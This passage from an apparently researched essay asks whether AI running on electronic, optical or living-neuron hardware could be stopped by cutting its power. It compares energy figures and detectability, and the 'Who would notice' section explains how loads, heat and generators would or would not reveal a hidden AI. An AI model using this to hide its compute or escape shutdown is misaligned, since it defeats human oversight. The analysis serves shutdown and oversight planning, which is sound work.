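Vaire Computing, a London startup, is behind the best-known attempt to sell reversible chips. In May 2025 it told Kahn (2025) of *Fortune* that early tests suggested it could halve the electricity many computations need, but nobody had independently verified this. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that Vaire's test chip, Ice River, includes the power supply that recycles the energy. TechRadar's *'More like a pendulum than a hammer'* puts the saving at around 30%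 and calls the chip a proof of concept. Vaire's chief technology officer, Hannah Earley, told eeNews Europe that the company had deliberately kept the first chip's logic simple, with just adders and shift registers (which pass bits along a line). t3n's *Chips mit recycelter Energie* (2026) says that further demonstrators still had to follow.

Other groups got this far before Vaire. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (DeBenedictis, 2026) reports that about a dozen research programs have made adiabatic test chips. Many of the chips worked as expected, but none became a commercial product. DeBenedictis blames the inductors, the coils that store the recovered energy between cycles, and proposes superconducting ones. He has an interest in that diagnosis, but even by his own numbers, an Nvidia B200, a current AI accelerator, would need hundreds of layers of his inductors, while a small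 chip for controlling quantum computers would need one.

A digital chip spends energy on keeping its 0s and 1s distinct despite thermal noise. *Thermodynamic* computing, as Fischer and colleagues describe it, instead uses systems that settle into a low-energy state by themselves, with the problem set up so that this state encodes the answer. Two American startups, Normal Computing and Extropic, announced early chips based on related ideas in 2025, for much smaller tasks than running a large language model. This approach does not get around premise 2 either, because a system that has settled does nothing more until something puts energy in to set up the next problem.

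### How far today's chips are from the limit

Premise 2 therefore holds for every substrate, but physics requires very little energy. The example model performs 5 trillion operations a second. Even if each one erased a thousand bits, the Landauer limit would be about 14 millionths of a watt, which the coin-sized battery in a car key could supply for about five years.

Nobody knows how to build anything close to this. Bérut and colleagues put the energy of a logic operation on a silicon chip at about 1,000 times the limit, while Thornton puts it at about a million times. The estimates probably differ because they count different amounts of the wiring. *Reliability and operation cost of underdamped memories during cyclic erasures* (2023) suggests that speed accounts for part of the gap between chips and the limit, because faster erasures use extra energy in proportion to their speed.

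The human brain is better evidence of what is achievable, because it already runs on roughly 20 watts, about as much as a bright LED lamp. This shows that general intelligence doesn't need a data center. The brain also fits premise 2, since people lose consciousness within about ten seconds when blood stops reaching it.

The fact that a brain runs on 20 watts does not show that silicon could do the same work on 20 watts. The brain has memory and processing in the same place, and nobody knows how to copy its design. It also relies on a body to feed, cool and protect it, and that body uses several times as much energy as the brain. Dividing the wattages of brains and chips doesn't give their relative efficiency either, because a server can answer many people at once.

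### What the example model draws

Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues (2026), in *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor*, compare their optical processor with Nvidia's H200, a common accelerator. Nvidia's figures for the H200 are 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second at 700 watts, or about 5.65 TOPS/W (trillions of operations per second for each watt). At that rate, the example model's arithmetic takes:

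5 trillion operations a second ÷ 5.65 trillion operations a second per watt ≈ 0.9 watts

Nvidia's figure applies when half the weights are zero in a regular pattern, which lets the chip skip them. Otherwise the answer is about 1.8 watts, still less than a phone charger delivers.

But the weights also have to be in fast memory. According to Patel and Singh, an H200 has 141 gigabytes of it. The model needs a terabyte, so it takes eight chips, which together draw up to 5.6 kilowatts, thousands of times more than the arithmetic requires.

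The main reason is that the chips are needed for their memory, and the model uses little of their processing capacity. Eight H200s can perform almost 16,000 trillion operations a second without skipping any weights, and one copy of the model uses 0.03% of that. It reads 2.5 terabytes a second from memory, about 7% of the 38.4 the chips can deliver. A mostly idle chip still has to power its memory and circuits, but it draws less than its maximum, so 5.6 kilowatts is an upper bound for the accelerators.

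Moving the data also takes more energy than calculating with it. Patel and Singh give 1,300 to 2,600 trillionths of a joule for fetching eight bytes from separate memory, which comes to 400 to 800 watts for the example model. Their figures are for older chips. The memory in an H200 is several times more efficient, but it would still use far more than the 1 or 2 watts needed for the arithmetic.

Operators reduce the waste by serving many users together, so that the chip uses each weight it fetches for all of them. A more radical answer is to build the weights into the chip. *Hardwired*, by aicentral, describes a card from the startup Taalas with a model of 8 billion weights permanently etched into its silicon. Taalas claims the card produces about 17,000 tokens a second on 200 watts, or around 0.01 joules per token. Nobody had published independent tests. Holding the example model's trillion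 weights this way would take about 125 such chips.

| What is counted | Power |
|---|---|
| Landauer limit for the example model, at 1,000 erased bits per operation | 0.000014 watts |
| Its arithmetic at an H200's peak efficiency | 0.9 to 1.8 watts |
| Human brain | About 20 watts |
| Eight H200s at full draw | 5,600 watts |
| Largest AI data center | About 946,000,000 watts |

The last figure is for xAI's Colossus 2. In September 2026, it ranked first in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, a list by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development. The data center's 946 megawatts could power about 170,000 groups of eight H200s.

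### Who would notice

The size of a load largely determines where its power can come from and whether outsiders can detect it.

| Load | Similar to | Possible supply | What outsiders could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 watts | An LED lamp | Battery | Practically nothing |
| 700 watts (one H200) | A microwave oven | Household socket | Little, even in a home |
| 5.6 kilowatts (eight H200s) | An electric car charger | Household connection or portable generator | High, steady use in a home, but little in an office building |
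| 1 megawatt | A large hospital | Its own transformer, or large generators | The electricity company knows the customer, and cooling equipment is visible |
| 946 megawatts | The output of a nuclear reactor | High-voltage grid connection or an on-site power plant | Construction, power lines and cooling, even from orbit |

Heat is harder to hide than electricity use. A generator keeps a computer off the electricity company's meters, but practically every watt the computer uses still becomes heat. Epoch AI estimates the power of large data centers partly from satellite images of their cooling equipment. In 2021, police in the English West Midlands raided an industrial unit they thought was a cannabis farm, partly because a drone had detected a lot of heat. They found about 100 computers mining Bitcoin on stolen electricity.

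That case also shows how ambiguous the signal is, since the police were looking for something else. Eight H200s at full draw give off about as much heat as four electric space heaters and use as much electricity as four or five average American homes. In a house, this would stand out on the electricity bill, but so would an electric car or a heated pool. In an office building or a factory, it would go unnoticed among the other uses. US police also generally need a warrant to point a thermal camera at a home, under the Supreme Court's ruling in *Kyllo v. United States* (2001).

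### More efficient chips

Greater efficiency moves a given AI up this table, toward supplies that are harder to find. How fast this happens depends on what becomes more efficient. Patel and Singh's figures show that Nvidia's B200 performs almost three times as many operations per watt as the A100 from 2020. But both chips, like the H200, hold about 0.2 gigabytes of fast memory per watt. The example model would need six B200s, which draw up to 6 kilowatts, slightly more than the eight H200s they would replace.

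Faster chips have hardly reduced the power needed to run a single copy of a large model, and savings are more likely to come from changing the model. Patel and Singh report that developers can store weights in three or four bits with little loss of accuracy. At four bits each, the example model's weights would fit on four H200s drawing 2.8 kilowatts in total. A model with a tenth as many weights, at one byte each, would fit on a single H200 and could run from a household socket. It is unknown whether such a model could be as dangerous as the large one, but developers have strong commercial reasons to make small models more capable.

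The largest sites will not become harder to find as computing becomes more efficient, because developers tend to use the gains for bigger models and more users. Patel and Singh cite a forecast from the International Energy Agency that data centers' electricity use will roughly double between 2025 and 2030. Premise 3, that the supply passes through points people can find and shut, is secure for the sites that train the most advanced models. It is much weaker for a finished model run elsewhere, and it will weaken further as models need less power. For those systems, records of who bought the accelerators may be more useful than electricity meters. Eight H200s cost around $250,000 at the prices Patel and Singh give, and buying them is much more unusual than using the 5.6 kilowatts they draw.

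## Computing with light

Light was the only substrate in Fischer and colleagues' comparison estimated to be as fast as a silicon accelerator. It has also been used to run small versions of the networks behind today's language models, so it is the most likely candidate to replace electronic arithmetic in advanced AI soon, if anything does. Light also raises a question about premise 2 that electricity doesn't, because sunlight reaches many places without anyone supplying it.

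### How light multiplies a matrix by a vector

A layer of a neural network computes many weighted sums of the same inputs. The list of inputs is a vector and the table of weights is a matrix, so running the layer means multiplying the matrix by the vector. This multiplication makes up most of a language model's arithmetic, and it is the operation that optical processors perform.

Light can compute a weighted sum because filters multiply brightness and sensors add it. Glass that lets half the light through dims a beam of brightness 0.8 to 0.4. Darker glass that lets a fifth through dims a second beam from 0.5 to 0.1. A sensor that catches both dimmed beams measures 0.5, which is the weighted sum.

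Meyer and colleagues built a processor on this principle, with nine inputs and three outputs, that fits in a standard server rack. It works in five steps:

1. A laser shines into a tiny ring, which turns its light into a set of evenly spaced wavelengths. The inputs travel on different wavelengths, so their brightnesses add without interference.
2. Converters turn each input from a digital number into a voltage. The voltage controls a modulator, which absorbs more or less of the beam.
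3. Channels in the silicon, called waveguides, split the beams and carry them to a grid of cells. Each cell has another modulator, which lets through a fraction of the light that represents one weight.
4. All the beams for one output fall on the same photodetector, which produces a current proportional to their total brightness.
5. An amplifier turns the current into a voltage, and another converter turns the voltage back into a digital number.

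The signal travels as light only between the modulators in step 2 and the detectors in step 4. Brightness can't be negative, but many weights are, so Meyer and colleagues represent each weight as the difference between two cells.

Other processors use interference instead of absorption. An interferometer splits a beam in two, delays one half by less than a wavelength and joins the halves again. The light stays bright if the crests of the two waves line up and goes dark if crests meet troughs. A mesh of interferometers can multiply by a matrix while absorbing little light, but each weight depends on many delays at once. According to Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2026) in *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence*, an ordinary processor takes about 1.5 milliseconds to calculate the delays for a 12-by-12 matrix. That hardly matters if the weights stay the same. But language models also use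 attention, which compares each token with the earlier ones, and both sets of numbers being multiplied are new every time.

Light's advantage is that a waveguide doesn't have to be charged and discharged like a wire, and it can carry many wavelengths at once. Larger grids should also be more efficient, because a grid with *n* inputs and *n* outputs does *n*² multiplications with only about 2*n* sets of converters. Light has no speed advantage, because in a chip, as Zhu and colleagues point out, it moves at only 30% to 50% of its speed in empty space, about as fast as a signal in a good electrical line.

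### Running existing networks

The American company Lightmatter has built one of the largest optical processors. *Universal photonic artificial intelligence acceleration* (Ahmed, Baghdadi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the processor ran the image classifier ResNet, the 2018 language model BERT and a program that plays Atari games, and claims "near-electronic precision for many workloads". *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers* (Dumé, 2025) describes a package of six chips with four 128-by-128 optical grids. The package performs 65.5 trillion operations a second on 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of optical power.

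Most of the package is electronic. Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* reports 50 billion transistors, nearly as many as in Nvidia's A100, and about 1 million optical components. Memory and control are electronic, and dedicated circuits keep each optical component stable when the temperature changes. The electronics probably also limit its speed. Lightmatter's *Building What Comes Next* reports that one matrix-vector product takes 200 trillionths of a second, but at 65.5 trillion operations a second, each grid completes only one product every 2 billionths of a second, ten times as long.

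The networks ran without modification, so people could use weights from a GPU on this hardware. Premise 5, that no copy is running elsewhere, is therefore no more likely to hold with such a processor than with silicon.

According to heise online's *First light processors operate AI efficiently*, Lightmatter's processor reached 90% of a conventional processor's accuracy on image classification but just under 30% on natural-language questions. Mario Chemnitz, a photonics researcher at the University of Jena, told heise online that Lightmatter had not disclosed enough for a conclusive evaluation. He still calculated that the processor was three times as fast as Nvidia's A100 and ten times as energy-efficient. His ratios appear to match Nvidia's rating for 32-bit arithmetic, which developers seldom use to run AI models. At 16 bits, Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion operations a second, almost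 five times Lightmatter's figure for its own processor. Lightmatter now describes its processor as research and concentrates on optical links between electronic chips.

Meyer and colleagues published more detail about their much smaller processor. A single pass through the grid gave results that were off by 19% on average. Averaging four passes reduced the error to 11%, and further averaging reduced it to about 3%, where it leveled off because the weights were slightly wrong. With four passes, the processor recognized 98.1% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard test, compared with about 91% for a single pass. On CIFAR-10, a harder test with small color photographs, it got 72.0% of 400 images right. The larger network for this test had to go through the grid in many small pieces, and errors built up. Running only its last layer electronically raised accuracy by 6%.

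Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) came closer to running a modern language model in *A native signed incoherent photonic matrix core on thin-film lithium niobate*. They used a 16-by-16 grid, made from a crystal that responds very quickly to voltage, to help run BERT-mini, a small relative of BERT, which sorted news articles into four topics. Its average accuracy was 0.905, compared with 0.930 when the same model ran on electronics. The optics handled the large multiplications, including those for attention. Electronics split the text into tokens, looked up the numbers for each token and did the nonlinear steps.

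The grid's sums were accurate to about 10 bits and stayed that accurate over 60 rounds of computation. This is encouraging, because small errors in an analog device can grow from layer to layer. But BERT-mini has only four layers, compared with around a hundred in a large language model. The grid's top speed of 51.2 trillion operations a second was calculated from how fast two of its input modulators responded, not measured in a run.

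In April 2026, the British startup Lumai claimed to have run language models with billions of parameters, far larger than BERT-mini, on optical hardware. Without an independent test, nobody outside Lumai can tell how much of the computation the optics performed.

### Doing more of the work in light

Converting between digital numbers and light uses a lot of energy, so some groups try to convert less often. A team led by Microsoft describes one way in *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, 2025). Light from 16 tiny LEDs passes through a liquid-crystal panel that holds the weights, then hits 16 detectors. Analog circuits then perform the nonlinear step and set the LEDs' brightness for the next round. Each round takes about 20 billionths of a second. The values settle after about nine rounds, and a converter reads the answer.

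This computer holds 256 weights, or 4,096 if it runs a network in parts, one after another. It classified images of digits and clothing, but a digital computer first condensed each image from 784 pixels to 16 numbers. That step took 12,544 weights, 49 times as many as the optics held. The design suits networks that repeat one step until the answer stops changing, and most language models don't work that way. Kalinin and colleagues project an efficiency of 500 TOPS/W for a larger version, more than 100 times that of leading GPUs, but nobody has built it.

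Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *All optical synthesis chip for large scale intelligent semantic vision generation*, measured a gain of similar size. Their chip, LightGen, uses millions of optical neurons to generate and edit images. They found it more than 100 times faster and more than 100 times more energy-efficient than leading electronic chips, even counting the whole process from input to output. This is the best evidence that computing with light can save a great deal of energy, but it concerns images, and other tasks may need more electronics. The group behind LightGen, SJTU OPTICompt Lab, says that adding electronics lets an optical chip do more but makes it slower and less efficient. A language model that has to store and reread thousands of earlier tokens needs a lot of electronics.

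Training is at a much earlier stage. Developers usually train optical networks digitally, and *Emerging integrated photonic neural network technologies for artificial intelligence* warns that accuracy can drop substantially on the real chip. Ashtiani, Idjadi and Kim put backpropagation on the optical chip itself, so that training corrects for the chip's flaws. They described the work in *Integrated photonic deep neural network with end-to-end on-chip backpropagation training* (2025) and later published it in *Nature* as *Integrated Photonic Neural Network with On-Chip Backpropagation Training* (2026).

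The chip matched an ideal digital model on two small classification tasks. It has two inputs, eight neurons in the middle and one output, connected by 24 weights. A small electronic controller still calculated the final output and its error. Ashtiani and colleagues say that a large optical processor that could compete with GPUs "seems to be a distant goal".

### What the example model would need

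The example model performs 5 trillion operations a second. Dividing that by each processor's efficiency gives the power for the arithmetic alone:

| Processor | Efficiency (TOPS/W) | Power for the arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Meyer and colleagues' prototype (projected) | 0.022 | About 230 watts |
| Lightmatter | 0.82 | About 6 watts |
| Nvidia H200 (electronic) | 2.8 to 5.65 | 0.9 to 1.8 watts |
| Microsoft's larger design (projected) | 500 | 0.01 watts |

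Existing optical hardware is therefore less efficient than a good GPU. In Meyer and colleagues' prototype, most of the energy goes to the converters and amplifiers, which a larger grid would use more efficiently. If power grows only with the number of inputs and outputs, a 32-by-32 grid would reach about 0.15 TOPS/W. Matching even the H200's lower figure would take a grid of roughly 600 by 600. The light from each input would then have to be split among 600 cells and still be bright enough to measure.

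Simulations by Zhu and colleagues are more favorable. One optical design, which uses fast modulators for both sets of numbers, came out more energy-efficient than Nvidia's B200. They also found that a converter's power doubles with every extra bit, so an eight-bit converter uses 16 times as much power as a four-bit one. Using fewer bits is risky, though, because large language models have a few outsized signals. Lightmatter gives each block of numbers a common scale, based on its largest value, and amplifies the results before converting them. This recovers some detail, but one huge value still leaves little precision for the other numbers in its block.

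Memory is the hardest problem, and Lightmatter calls it "a significant and unresolved challenge". Meyer and colleagues' grid holds 27 weights and takes 62 milliseconds to reload. The example model uses 50 billion weights for each token, so the grid would have to reload about 1.9 billion times, and one token would take more than three and a half years. Most of the delay comes from the control electronics, so a better design could be far faster. But even Lightmatter's four grids hold a total of only 65,536 weights. To produce 50 tokens a second, they would need a new set of weights loaded from electronic memory about 38 million times a second.

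The alternative is to keep every weight in the optics. Each module of Microsoft's larger design would hold 4 million weights, so the example model would need at least 250,000 modules. At full speed they would draw 8 megawatts, compared with up to 5.6 kilowatts for the eight H200s. Running them more slowly would save power but would not reduce the number of modules needed. Kalinin and colleagues expect their approach to reach at most 2 billion weights.

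### What happens when the power ends

An optical processor depends on electricity at nearly every step.

| Part | After its power ends |
|---|---|
| Lasers and LEDs | They stop emitting light |
| Input modulators | No new data enters |
| Weights | Those held by voltage or heat fade, while some materials keep theirs |
| Light already in the chip | It reaches a detector or is absorbed within nanoseconds |
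| Detectors, amplifiers and converters | They produce no usable output |
| Memory, control and nonlinear steps | They stop, as in any server |

After the power is cut, the light still inside an optical chip can keep computing for almost no time. *LightIN* describes a programmable optical chip in which a signal took about 60 trillionths of a second to travel 4.5 millimeters. The light left in Lightmatter's processor could complete at most one more product in each grid, or about a millionth of the operations the example model needs for one token.

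Some designs delay light on purpose. *Photonic convolutional neural network with pre-trained in situ training* (Ranjan, Thakral and Sehgal, 2026) describes a simulated image classifier that does its convolutions, nonlinear steps and other layers with light. The pixels enter one after another, and coiled waveguides delay the early ones until the later ones arrive. The longest delay is 58 billionths of a second, which requires 5 to 9 meters of waveguide. A complete classification takes less than a millionth of a second, and it would never finish if the laser stopped when only half the image had entered.

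Their chip would also draw nearly 11 watts continuously for its 1,796 weights, even though it does all this work with light. At the same power per weight, the example model would need about 6 gigawatts.

If a data center's outside power were cut, an optical processor there would probably keep running for as long as stored energy fed its lasers and electronics, just as a GPU would. The power supplies inside a server hold enough charge to run it for milliseconds, and the data center's batteries last much longer.

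### Light without a power supply

A few optical components work without electricity, which is the best case against premise 2. In a *diffractive* network, light passes through patterned structures that bend and mix it, and the pattern of light at the far end gives the answer. Laser Focus World's *Photons power AI chip, calculations at speed of light* (2026) describes a chip from the University of Sydney that calculates as light crosses structures only tens of micrometers wide. A purely passive structure needs no power of its own, but its weights are fixed when it is made. If its light comes from a laser, it stops computing as soon as the laser is turned off.

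Daylight is different because nobody can switch it off. A patterned sheet in a window could, in principle, transform the light from the scene outside every day without a power supply. A camera lens already does something like this when it forms an image. For such a device, premise 2 holds only if "energy supply" includes daylight, and people would have to cover or break the device to stop it.

But this is far from an advanced AI. Passive materials mostly just add light waves together, and a network also needs nonlinear steps. Chips can perform these steps with light, as Penn Engineering describes, but such effects generally require light far more intense than daylight. The signal would also fade. If each layer let through 90% of the light, only about 0.003% would remain after 100 layers, so a deep network needs amplifiers, which need power. A language model must also store each new token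 and use it to produce the next one, and a fixed sheet can't store anything. To send a message or make a payment, the system would have to be connected to powered equipment.

Phase-change materials, which are also used in rewritable DVDs, can store an optical weight by switching between a glassy and a crystalline state that let different amounts of light through. The weight remains when the power is cut, but nothing computes with it until the light and electronics come back, so these materials are more relevant to premise 4, which concerns restarting, than to premise 2. According to Zhu and colleagues, they also wear out with repeated rewriting, which may make them unsuitable for training. Other designs store a weight as charge on a small capacitor, and that charge leaks away.

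Sunlight can also power a computer through solar panels. In full sun, about 28 square meters of typical panels could supply the eight H200s' maximum of 5.6 kilowatts. Solar power would weaken premise 3, since no electricity company would supply the site, but it works just as well for electronic chips as for optical ones.

Optical processors barely change premise 3 either. Arithmetic uses so little of the example model's power that optical arithmetic would save almost nothing even if it used no energy. The model would still need the same electronic memory and nearly the same power supply. An optical processor also adds something people can shut off, because it stops if either its electronics or its light source stops. The supply would become harder to find only if optics also reduced the energy needed for memory, or if savings like LightGen's carried over to language models.

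Optical hardware could, however, weaken efforts to track who buys accelerators, an alternative to monitoring electricity use, because a register that covered only GPUs would miss optical processors. Dumé notes that Lightmatter and its rival Lightelligence both made their optical chips with standard chipmaking processes, so existing factories could produce such processors in quantity.

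## Computing with living neurons

Like a GPU, an optical processor stops when its lasers or electronics lose power. Living neurons get their energy from glucose and oxygen, so cutting electrical power doesn't directly interrupt their supply. Premise 2, that hardware stops computing when its energy supply stops, may therefore be true or false depending on which supply people cut.

### How a dish of neurons computes

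Researchers usually make human stem cells by reprogramming blood or skin cells, then use chemicals or added genes to turn the stem cells into neurons. They spread the neurons over a *multi-electrode array*, a chip covered with tiny metal contacts, and keep them in a warm nutrient liquid. Over the following weeks, the neurons grow connections called synapses and begin to fire without outside signals. Some groups instead use *organoids*, small balls of brain tissue grown from stem cells.

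A neuron is a little like a rechargeable battery. Pumps in its membrane use energy from glucose and oxygen to push sodium out of the cell. When the neuron fires, sodium rushes back in and causes a spike, a voltage change that lasts about a thousandth of a second and can trigger other neurons. An electrode can set off spikes in nearby cells with a pulse of current, and it can also detect their spikes. A computer can therefore use the culture like this:

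1. Software turns the input into a pattern of pulses, for example with faster pulses for larger numbers.
2. The electrodes deliver the pulses, and activity spreads through the culture.
3. The electrodes record the spikes that follow.
4. Software converts the number or timing of the spikes into an output, such as "move up".
5. In some experiments, the electrodes then deliver one kind of pulse if the output was right and another if it was wrong.

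The feedback in step 5 is the closest equivalent to training. Firing strengthens some synapses and weakens others, so the culture may respond differently the next time. In experiments without feedback, the tissue serves as a reservoir, like the silicone arm or the bucket of water, and researchers train only the software that reads the spikes.

### Pong in a dish

*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes DishBrain, a system that connected neurons to a simplified version of the video game Pong. Each electrode array held about 800,000 mouse cells or a million human ones. Eight electrodes signaled the ball's position, and spikes in other areas moved the paddle up or down. After a hit, every electrode delivered the same short burst of pulses. After a miss, the culture received four seconds of unpredictable pulses, and the ball restarted in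 a random direction.

The design is based on the free energy principle, a theory that living systems act to make what they sense more predictable. If the theory is right, a culture should drift toward activity that hits the ball, because hits keep its input predictable. Kagan and colleagues say their results support the theory but don't prove it. They also mention another possible explanation, that regular pulses stabilize synapses and irregular ones disrupt them.

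The researchers compared the first five minutes of play with the next fifteen in 399 sessions. The controls were arrays with liquid but no cells, a simulated paddle that moved at random, and living cultures that moved the paddle but received no information about the ball. Only the mouse and human cultures that received this information improved, and in the last fifteen minutes their rallies were longer than those of every control group.

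For the 138 human sessions, the reported statistic (t = 10.44) implies an average improvement of about 0.9 standard deviations, which is a large effect. The p-value of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ is calculated as if the sessions were independent, but they came from only 11 cultures. The human cultures also began worse than the empty arrays, so part of their improvement was recovery from a poor start.

A second experiment, with 486 sessions, tested whether the feedback mattered. Cultures improved as they played when they received predictable pulses after hits and unpredictable ones after misses, but not when they received only the ball's position. This is the best evidence that something in the cells was adapting to the game. But the improvement did not reliably last from day to day, and the cultures "appeared to relearn associations with each new session."

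The title's claim of "sentience" caused more argument than the data did. Thirty neuroscientists signed *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), a letter objecting to the claim that a single layer of cells had shown intelligent and sentient behavior. The DishBrain team replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* (Kagan, Razi and colleagues, 2023) that by "sentience" they had meant responsiveness to sensory impressions, a technical sense they had defined in the original paper. They denied seeking publicity and proposed that future papers include glossaries.

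The reply clarifies what they meant, but the word was likely to mislead because, as *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* points out, some people use it for mere responsiveness and others for experiences that feel good or bad. A neuroscientist told the Science Media Centre, a British press office, that the dishes were "not SciFi style intelligence" and that their responses were simple.

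The NESS (2022), a skeptics' blog, disputes that the cells played Pong at all, because software could have displayed the same inputs and outputs as hundreds of other things. This is a fair point about the game, but it doesn't explain why rallies got longer only with feedback. A better reason to be modest about the result is that Google DeepMind's software had mastered Pong many years earlier, as Scientific American noted.

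The next well-known system, Brainoware, used an organoid as a reservoir. In 2023 Feng Guo's team at Indiana University Bloomington sent 240 recordings of eight speakers to the organoid as pulses and used software to identify each speaker from its response. According to *Real-time sensing-integrated organoid-on-a-chip platforms*, accuracy rose from about 51% to 78% with training, compared with 12.5% for guessing, and the organoid's connections changed too. The software readout contributed to the 78%, so that figure doesn't measure what the tissue learned. ScienceAlert's *Scientists built a functional computer with human brain tissue* reports that Brainoware was slightly less accurate than AI on ordinary hardware.

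### Neurons in a server rack

Cortical Labs, the Melbourne company behind DishBrain, now sells a computer called the CL1. It combines neurons, electrodes and life support in one box, keeps the cells alive for up to six months and costs about $35,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Human brain cells set to power two new data centers*. Customers can also use one over the internet.

In August 2026, Cortical Labs and its partners showed a rack of 20 units at the National University of Singapore. Nexithon Technologies' *The Biological Data Center* (2026) reports that a site in Melbourne already runs 120 units. TechSpot's *That Doom-running, human brain cell-powered computer is headed for data centers* says Cortical Labs plans up to 1,000 in Singapore.

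Even the number of neurons in a CL1 is uncertain. Tom's Hardware gives 200,000. IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) gives 16 million for the Singapore rack, or 800,000 per unit, and *Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2026) gives about 8 million.

The main selling point is low energy use. Stan (2026) reports in *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating* that the company puts each unit at about 25 watts. Its chief executive has said that the system uses less energy than a handheld calculator. Both claims could be true if the second covers only the cells. A human brain uses 20 watts for 86 billion neurons, so at the same rate 800,000 neurons would use about 0.2 milliwatts. More than 99.99% of a CL1's power would then go to electronics and life support. Neither figure measures how much useful work the machine does, and Nexithon Technologies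 found no published benchmark behind the energy claim.

In *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks*, Schottlender, Volkova and colleagues (2026) used one CL1 culture to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s. They shrank each image from 784 pixels to 16 so that each pixel had its own electrode. Their best session reached 95.6% accuracy. It used short bursts of pulses whose spacing represented a pixel's brightness. Four other combinations of input and readout methods reached only 51% to 63%. With four digits instead of two, accuracy fell to 50.6%, compared with 25% for guessing.

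The burst method reached 95.6%, but it had 55 sessions in which to produce a good result, while each of the others had one to seven. Software trained on the culture's responses had already reached 91.9% before any feedback, so feedback can account for only a few percentage points. Most of the other combinations did worse with feedback than without it. Telling a 0 from a 1 is also among the easiest tasks in image recognition, since a 1 usually has ink in the middle and a 0 doesn't. Meyer and colleagues' small optical processor distinguished all ten digits with 98.1% accuracy.

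*Embodied Neurocomputation* (Zhou, Tanneberg et al., 2026), a study by Cortical Labs and Honda, reports the largest search so far for ways to communicate with neurons. Cultures of neurons steered a simulated agent toward food on a six-by-six grid. They received one signal when the smell of food was strongest ahead, a second when it was strongest to the left, and a third when it was strongest to the right or behind. The researchers tried about 1,300 settings for the signal pulses, using 26 cultures over more than 4,000 hours, and found 12 that consistently produced learning.

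With those settings, the cultures scored higher than a *deep Q-network*, a standard program that learns by trial and error, after the same number of steps. This result favors neurons, and the researchers repeated the promising settings four times to rule out lucky runs. But the longest test had 150 steps, and deep Q-networks usually need thousands to learn. The winning strategy could also be written in three lines of code, because the signal almost gives the direction to turn.

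Other groups are at a similar stage. *Advanced Brain‐on‐a‐Chip for Wetware Computing* describes a platform from the Swiss company FinalSpark that gives researchers round-the-clock remote access to 16 human brain organoids. Cortical Labs has connected neurons to a simplified version of the game Doom. Antena 3's *Un startup construiește primul „centru biologic de date” din lume* describes such systems as still very limited.

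### What cultured neurons lack

Neurons meet some of the requirements for running an advanced AI better than others. The storage figure assumes 800,000 neurons with 1,000 synapses each, and the speed figure comes from the earlier estimate based on the survey by Fischer and colleagues.

| Requirement | Cultured neurons today |
|---|---|
| Storage | About 0.8 billion synapses per culture, compared with the example model's trillion weights |
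| Speed | 0.1 to 10 seconds per token, even with enough neurons |
| Nonlinear response | Good, since a neuron fires only above a threshold |
| Adjustable weights | Firing changes synapses, but nobody can set each one |
| Precision | The same input can produce different responses |
| Input and output | 60 usable electrodes on a CL1 |
| Stability | Cells live for months, but electrode signals drift and learning may not last until the next day |
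| Manufacture at scale | Every culture grows differently and takes weeks or months to mature |

Input and output are currently the tightest limit. Schottlender and colleagues' culture took about three hours to classify 1,000 images, or 11 seconds for each yes-or-no answer. A language model chooses each token from a list of perhaps 100,000, which is equivalent to about 17 such answers. At that speed, one token would take about three minutes even if every answer were right, compared with 20 milliseconds for the example model.

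More electrodes would help, but flat arrays can't reach most of an organoid's tissue. They touch only the neurons on its surface, as *Real-time sensing-integrated organoid-on-a-chip platforms* explains.

Developers also couldn't load a finished model into a culture. Its weights would have to become the strengths of hundreds of millions of synapses or more, and 60 electrodes can neither set nor measure them individually. Developers would have to train each culture from the beginning, and what worked on one might fail on the next, which is why Zhou and colleagues tested each setting on several cultures at once. Because the synapses can't be measured individually, nobody could copy what a culture had learned. Premise 5, that no copy is running elsewhere, would therefore be more secure than with silicon. Geoffrey Hinton calls this kind of computing, in which knowledge is lost with the hardware,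 mortal computation.

Neurons support intelligence in the human brain, but the brain has a detailed structure that develops over years, blood vessels that feed every part of it, and millions of nerve fibers connecting it to eyes, ears and muscles. Neuron cultures have none of these. Organoids without blood vessels can't grow large because oxygen doesn't reach the cells in the middle.

Adding more dishes wouldn't make up for this. Matching the brain's 86 billion neurons would take about 107,000 CL1 units with 800,000 neurons each. They would cost $3.8 billion and draw 2.7 megawatts, over 100,000 times as much power as a brain. The cultures would still be separate, communicating only through their electrodes. An AI that used neurons in the next few years would probably be mostly digital, and the digital part would stop in a power cut like any other server.

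### When the electricity stops

A CL1's cells use glucose and oxygen, while electricity powers its electrodes, life support and software. *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids* describes tissue, hardware and software as layers that must work together before an organoid can process information usefully.

The interface stops first, and within seconds of losing all its electricity the machine can no longer deliver pulses, record spikes or interpret them. The neurons keep firing because the liquid around them still contains fuel. Premise 2, taken literally, is false here because part of the hardware is still active after people cut the power.

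It is unclear whether this activity counts as computing. DishBrain's control sessions are a partial test. Living cultures that received no information about the ball kept firing and moving the paddle, but they did not improve. A power cut would remove a culture's output as well as its input. Its neurons would still affect one another, so it would have more causal structure than a rock warming in the sun, but it could not exchange messages with anything outside. An AI running on such a culture would therefore stop affecting the outside world almost as quickly as one running on a GPU.

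How long the cells would survive without life support is harder to establish, because the experiments above depended on it. These estimates come instead from general physiology and cell-culture practice. A milliliter of culture liquid typically contains 0.5 to 4.5 milligrams of glucose, or about 7 to 70 joules. If 800,000 neurons used 0.2 milliwatts, this would last them between ten hours and four days. The oxygen dissolved in the same milliliter would last only about eight minutes, though more dissolves from the air if the container isn't sealed. Neurons in a dish probably use less energy than neurons in a brain, so both figures are likely too low.

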